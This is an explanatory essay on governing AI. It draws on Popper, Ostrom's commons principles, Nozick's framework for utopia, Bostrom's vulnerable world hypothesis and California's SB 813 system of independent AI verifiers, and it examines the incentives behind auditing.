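Some opponents of handover say that AI companies are playing God. In 1980 the leaders of three large American religious organisations used the phrase in a letter to President Carter about genetic engineering. A presidential commission examined their concerns and reported in 1982 that theologians worried about how people would use gene splicing and who would control it, but did not object to the technique itself.

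The phrase can mean that people are attempting something beyond their wisdom. An engineer who expects to specify the right values for all future generations could be accused of this, even if everyone has agreed to let her try. The objection is weaker if the system is modest, well tested and easy to correct. It also applies less well to citizens who want an AI to govern because they doubt their own wisdom.

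"Playing God" can also mean that a few people are deciding for everyone else. Critics said that doctors who developed in vitro fertilisation were playing God, but couples who disapproved could refuse the treatment. Nobody can refuse a government in the same way. The critic in Obsolete accepts that individuals may hand particular decisions to machines, but objects to a small group of technologists doing it for everyone, permanently. Permanence is a separate objection, because a majority could consent to a handover that later generations could not undo.

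Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, argues from the Book of Genesis that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, NDTV Profit reports. On this view, people hold their authority in trust and may not give it to a machine, however well it governs. A handover that voters had approved and could reverse would answer the objections about consent and permanence, but Moore would presumably still reject it. People who don't share his faith might agree that they have a duty to govern themselves, but they would need another reason, such as Mill's fear of what people become when they stop.

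## Can the rules be designed and the rest left to grow?

People who want neither a ruling AI nor unrestrained competition often favour a compromise in which an authority sets a few general rules and leaves everything else to develop. Hayek's assembly for general rules was one version, and Krier's scheme for bargaining agents is another. Someone still has to decide which rules to include, and someone has to enforce them.

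### Changing one institution at a time

Popper, who wanted rulers to be removable, also argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that they should reform society through "piecemeal engineering", which redesigns single institutions such as unemployment insurance or arbitration courts. He opposed "utopian engineering", which starts from a blueprint for a whole society. He thought people could agree more easily on which evils to fight, such as hunger, than on what a perfect society would look like. Small reforms are also easier to learn from, because a government that changes its schools, taxes and courts in the same year can't easily tell which change caused which result.

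Some reforms don't work in pieces. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right one morning in September 1967, all vehicles had to switch at the same time. Popper's method can accommodate such reforms, because it limits how much of society a reform covers, not how quickly it happens. But the method also assumes that people will notice a mistake and still be able to correct it, and a sufficiently dangerous technology might leave them unable to do so.

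### Many authorities at once

People can learn faster if many places try different rules at the same time. This is one attraction of polycentric governance, in which many authorities overlap. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom tested the idea in the early 1970s by comparing police forces around Indianapolis. She found that small suburban departments generally served residents at least as well as the large city force served similar neighbourhoods. Crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale, so the best size of authority depended on the task.

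Ostrom won a Nobel prize in 2009 for her later work on shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed these for centuries without state control or private ownership, though many economists had assumed that users would ruin them without one or the other. The Swiss village of Törbel, for example, ruled in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could check this by counting cows. She found that the lasting arrangements tended to follow eight "design principles".

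| Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends |
| Fit with local conditions | Limits suit the place, and people who benefit more contribute more |
| A say in the rules | Most people under a rule can take part in changing it |
| Monitoring | Those who check on users are users themselves or answer to them |
| Graduated penalties | A first offence brings a small fine, and repeated offences bring larger ones |
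| Cheap dispute settlement | Users can get a quick local hearing |
| Freedom to organise | Outside governments let the users make their own rules |
| Nested layers | Small groups handle local matters, and larger bodies handle wider ones |

The field evidence for these principles is fairly good. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported, though they split three into more precise parts. Clark Gibson and colleagues studied 178 groups of forest users in 2005 and found that forests were in better condition where users regularly monitored one another. In a laboratory experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues published in 1992, groups that could neither talk nor fine each other earned about a fifth of the possible gains from a shared resource. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned about 90 per cent.

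The field studies mostly compare existing communities, so good conditions may have produced both the rules and the success. The cases in Ostrom's 1990 book involved between 50 and 15,000 people, most of whom expected to keep dealing with one another. They also managed resources that decline slowly. A small fine for a first offence makes sense when someone grazes one cow more than allowed, but not when the offence could kill thousands of people.

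### Communities that people can leave

Ostrom's villagers mostly shared a way of life, while the philosopher Robert Nozick wanted to accommodate people who didn't. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and asked whether one kind of society could be best for all of them. He proposed a "framework for utopia" in which people could found any kind of community that others would voluntarily join. A community could ban private property or require prayer, though the state around it could not impose either rule on everyone.

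Nozick thought competition between communities would protect their members. Suppose a nurse's work is worth $60,000 a year to each of several communities. One that offers her only $40,000 will lose her to another. But if machines nurse better than she does and her work is worth only $5,000, no community has much reason to offer more than that. She would still have the right to leave, but she might have nowhere to go. AGI could therefore weaken Nozick's framework for the same reason it weakens workers' bargaining power.

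Scott Alexander described a similar world in a 2014 essay, *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*. He imagined a sea full of empty islands, where any group that disliked its neighbours' customs could settle a new island and live by its own. A shared central government would stop the islands from invading one another and deal with harms that cross the water, such as pollution. It would also make sure that children learned about other islands and that anyone could leave.

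Alexander's central government has to do more than "live and let live" suggests, including inspecting schools in communities that want no outside influence and deciding which harms count. People on a strict religious island might say that their neighbours' broadcasts harm their children, and the neighbours might say the same about the island's sermons. Real territory is also scarce, so a new community usually has to take land that someone else already governs.

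The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that such frameworks aim for "viatopia", his term for a state of society from which people could reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. It would have a low risk of catastrophe, many open options, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making large decisions. Similarly, someone who doesn't yet know what career to choose can prepare by staying healthy and getting a broad education.

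In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill described a "lock-in paradox", in which a society may have to entrench some institutions to stop anyone from entrenching a single set of values. Viatopia therefore still requires choosing fundamental rules. People who think they already know God's law, or the one just economic system, will also see little reason to preserve alternatives.

### A community that breaks both rules

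The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo built a dangerous technology and stopped its members from leaving. In 1989 its leaders had a follower killed after he said he wanted to leave. They later built a plant near Mount Fuji to make the nerve gas sarin, which they released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks killed more than twenty people and injured thousands.

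Ostrom's principles would not have protected the passengers in Tokyo, who had no say in Aum's rules. Nozick's state would have had to act against the sarin attack, because it threatened people outside the community. Nozick is less clear about Aum's own members. He thought a free society would let an adult sell himself into slavery, so his framework might enforce a vow never to leave. Alexander's islands would not enforce such a vow. A viatopia would also have to protect the right to leave if it was to keep people free to change their minds.

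An authority that protects people's right to leave a community needs to know when someone wants to leave and have enough force to get them out. In November 1978 the American congressman Leo Ryan went to Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana, to find out whether members of the Peoples Temple were free to leave. Some asked to go with him, but he could call on no force strong enough to protect them from the community. Gunmen from the settlement killed Ryan and four other people, and more than 900 people died at Jonestown the same day, most of them by poison.

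Even without violence, leaving can be too expensive. Hutterites, who farm in religious colonies in Canada and the United States, own everything in common. A Manitoba colony expelled some members who had changed their faith, and the expelled members sued for a share of its property. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada decided that they had no right to one. A rule that gave every departing member enough money to start again would make leaving more realistic, but it would make communal life harder to sustain.

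Even so, an ordinary state can do most of this. It can interview members in private, require that children learn about the outside world, and keep a police force stronger than any one community. Japan had enough power to stop Aum. Police found traces of sarin by-products near its compound months before the subway attack, but they were wary of interfering with a registered religion and raided the compound only two days after the attack.

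### How strong must the enforcer be?

Aum needed a factory, trained chemists and a lot of money, all of which police could have found. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if mass destruction became much easier. He compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagined a world where people could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through some metal between two sheets of glass. If millions of people could do this, somebody probably would.

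Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably stop states from harming one another, and some people will always have destructive motives. The remedies he considers are global governance and "preventive policing", the ability to stop almost any individual before they act. The extreme version of this policing is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when something looks wrong.

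How much policing this requires depends on how many people could cause the disaster. Suppose each laboratory able to make a certain weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing it each year.

| Who could make the weapon | Chance of at least one release in 50 years | Share of releases the police must prevent to bring this down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 laboratories | 5% | None |
| 1,000 laboratories | 99% | 99% |
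| 1 million laboratories | Almost certain | 99.999% |

Ordinary police might manage the first case, and perhaps the second if they knew where all the laboratories were. No police force has come close to managing the third. If only ten projects in the world could build a dangerous superintelligence, inspecting them would provide much of the enforcement needed, but if anyone could build one at home, the enforcer would need something like Bostrom's panopticon.

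The main objection to Bostrom's remedy is that the enforcer could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a government that could watch everyone had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of coming under a tyrant's control. Over fifty years, the chance would be about 22 per cent, and the tyrant would start with a complete record of everyone's conversations. Bostrom acknowledges this danger. He says that even if the hypothesis is true, total surveillance might not be the best policy overall, because it has risks of its own.

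We also don't know whether the urn contains a black ball of the worst kind. People have drawn many balls without finding one, but this is little reassurance, since nobody would have survived a fatal draw to report it. A society that built the panopticon as a precaution would certainly suffer its harms, to prevent a danger that might not exist.

The strongest practical objection is that narrower controls may be enough. States monitor uranium enrichment plants rather than everyone, and they could likewise monitor the large data centres that train the most capable models. This would help as long as training needs large numbers of expensive chips. Cheaper methods would gradually bring the same capability within reach of more people and make these controls less effective.

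In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. Better defences make each attack less damaging, so it matters less if the police miss some. They also don't require central surveillance. But nobody can choose whether a particular technology favours defence, and eighty years after the first nuclear weapons there is still no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

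The enforcer has to be stronger than any community it supervises, but it needs to watch everyone only if very many people could cause a disaster and no less intrusive defence works. A sensible framework would keep the number of people who could cause one small where possible.

### Principles from an AI company

In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on OpenAI's website, Ball (2026) sets out six general principles, which he notes are his own views and not the company's position. He argues that people should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if that means somewhat less security and growth, and should be responsible for misusing it. A "small but serious category of risks" requires collective action, which should be "as narrow and modest as possible". The law should favour individuals and small organisations over central power where it can, and human institutions should keep their primacy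 in world affairs.

Ball's sixth principle is that when an AI takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders, someone must be able to trace the action to a responsible person or organisation. He also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. He admits that his principles are in tension. He doesn't want maximum decentralisation, because he thinks a world where any malicious individual could easily harm millions has the wrong balance of power too.

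These principles fit a framework of the kind Nozick and Alexander describe, but they leave the hardest decisions open. "Narrow" collective action against the million laboratories in the table would still be very intrusive. Somebody also has to decide which risks count as serious. Existing California law defines catastrophic AI risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

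### California's verifiers

California has also tried to create private bodies that check AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can become an "independent verification organisation" (IVO). Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and describe the tests they would use. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO reports on its methods and funding once a year.

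SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. A developer that hires one gets only a modest legal benefit. If someone later sues over harm from the system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and bars them from reviewing their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

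Earlier drafts, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered developers much more. They first gave certified developers a defence against liability, then only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Lawmakers dropped both. In August they also removed a planned state commission and state safety standards, changes that BSA, a software industry group, welcomed.

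SB 813 resembles a proposal that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first published in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that legislators can't write technical rules fast enough, while an industry that writes its own standards makes choices that belong to the public. Under their plan, a government would set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that could achieve those outcomes, and every company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and would lose their licences if they missed the government's targets.

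This plan combines design and discovery roughly as Hayek wanted, since the state sets the goal and competitors look for ways to meet it. But SB 813 as enacted sets no public target and doesn't require anyone to use a verifier. In November 2026 an expert panel that included Hadfield recommended adding both. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the panel's proposals, which also cover emergency shutdowns and limits on AI that designs its own successors.

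| | Regulatory markets | SB 813 as enacted | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety target | The government | Nobody | The state |
| Must developers use a verifier? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who picks the verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Perhaps the state |
| What can happen to a developer with an unsafe system | The private regulator can penalise it | Nothing under this law | The state can order an emergency shutdown |

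### Who pays the verifier?

A developer that chooses and pays its verifier can take its business elsewhere after a bad report. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and many top-rated ones later collapsed. SB 813 bans payments that depend on the result, but a verifier that wants another contract next year still has a reason to be lenient.

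METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, already faces some of this pressure. CalMatters reports that one of its staff told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in its inquiry into OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. These facts show how much a verifier can depend on the company it is checking, though they don't show that METR softened a finding.

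Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory in *Both eyes open* to show how paying verifiers only when they catch someone can backfire. In their model, each verifier decides whether to invest in good tests, and companies see the verifier's choice before deciding whether to be careful. Suppose good tests cost a verifier 1 unit and the government pays a bounty of 2 for each unsafe company the verifier catches. If good tests frighten every company into behaving safely, the verifier catches nobody and loses 1. It does better to buy no tests, and the companies then take risks.

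Bova and colleagues recommend paying verifiers every time, except when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 2, a verifier that spends 1 on good tests now earns 1, while one without them earns nothing if the government discovers what it missed. If the government discovers this with probability *q*, the verifier without good tests earns 2(1 − *q*) on average, so good tests are more profitable only when *q* is above one half. For a payment of *g*, they are more profitable when *q* × *g* is greater than 1. A government that discovered only one failure in ten would have to pay more than ten times the cost of the tests.

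This is a serious difficulty for rare disasters, because a careless verifier might go undetected for years. The government would need its own experts to recheck some of the work, though the plan was meant to reduce the number it needs. The model also matches companies with verifiers, so it doesn't test what happens when companies can choose a lenient one.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, provide better evidence. In a two-year experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The result supports the California panel's suggestion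 that officials should consider assigning verifiers to companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund verifiers.

AI models are harder to audit than chimney smoke. Inspectors in Gujarat could measure the smoke again, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous, and the developer controls access to it. Only a few organisations have the skills to audit a model, so there would be few auditors to assign at random.

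California can enforce its rules on the largest American developers because many of them have their offices there. The panel would make them show that they can shut their models down, and would let the state order a shutdown when they refuse. But an order would not remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded, and it would not stop a developer in a country that ignored it.
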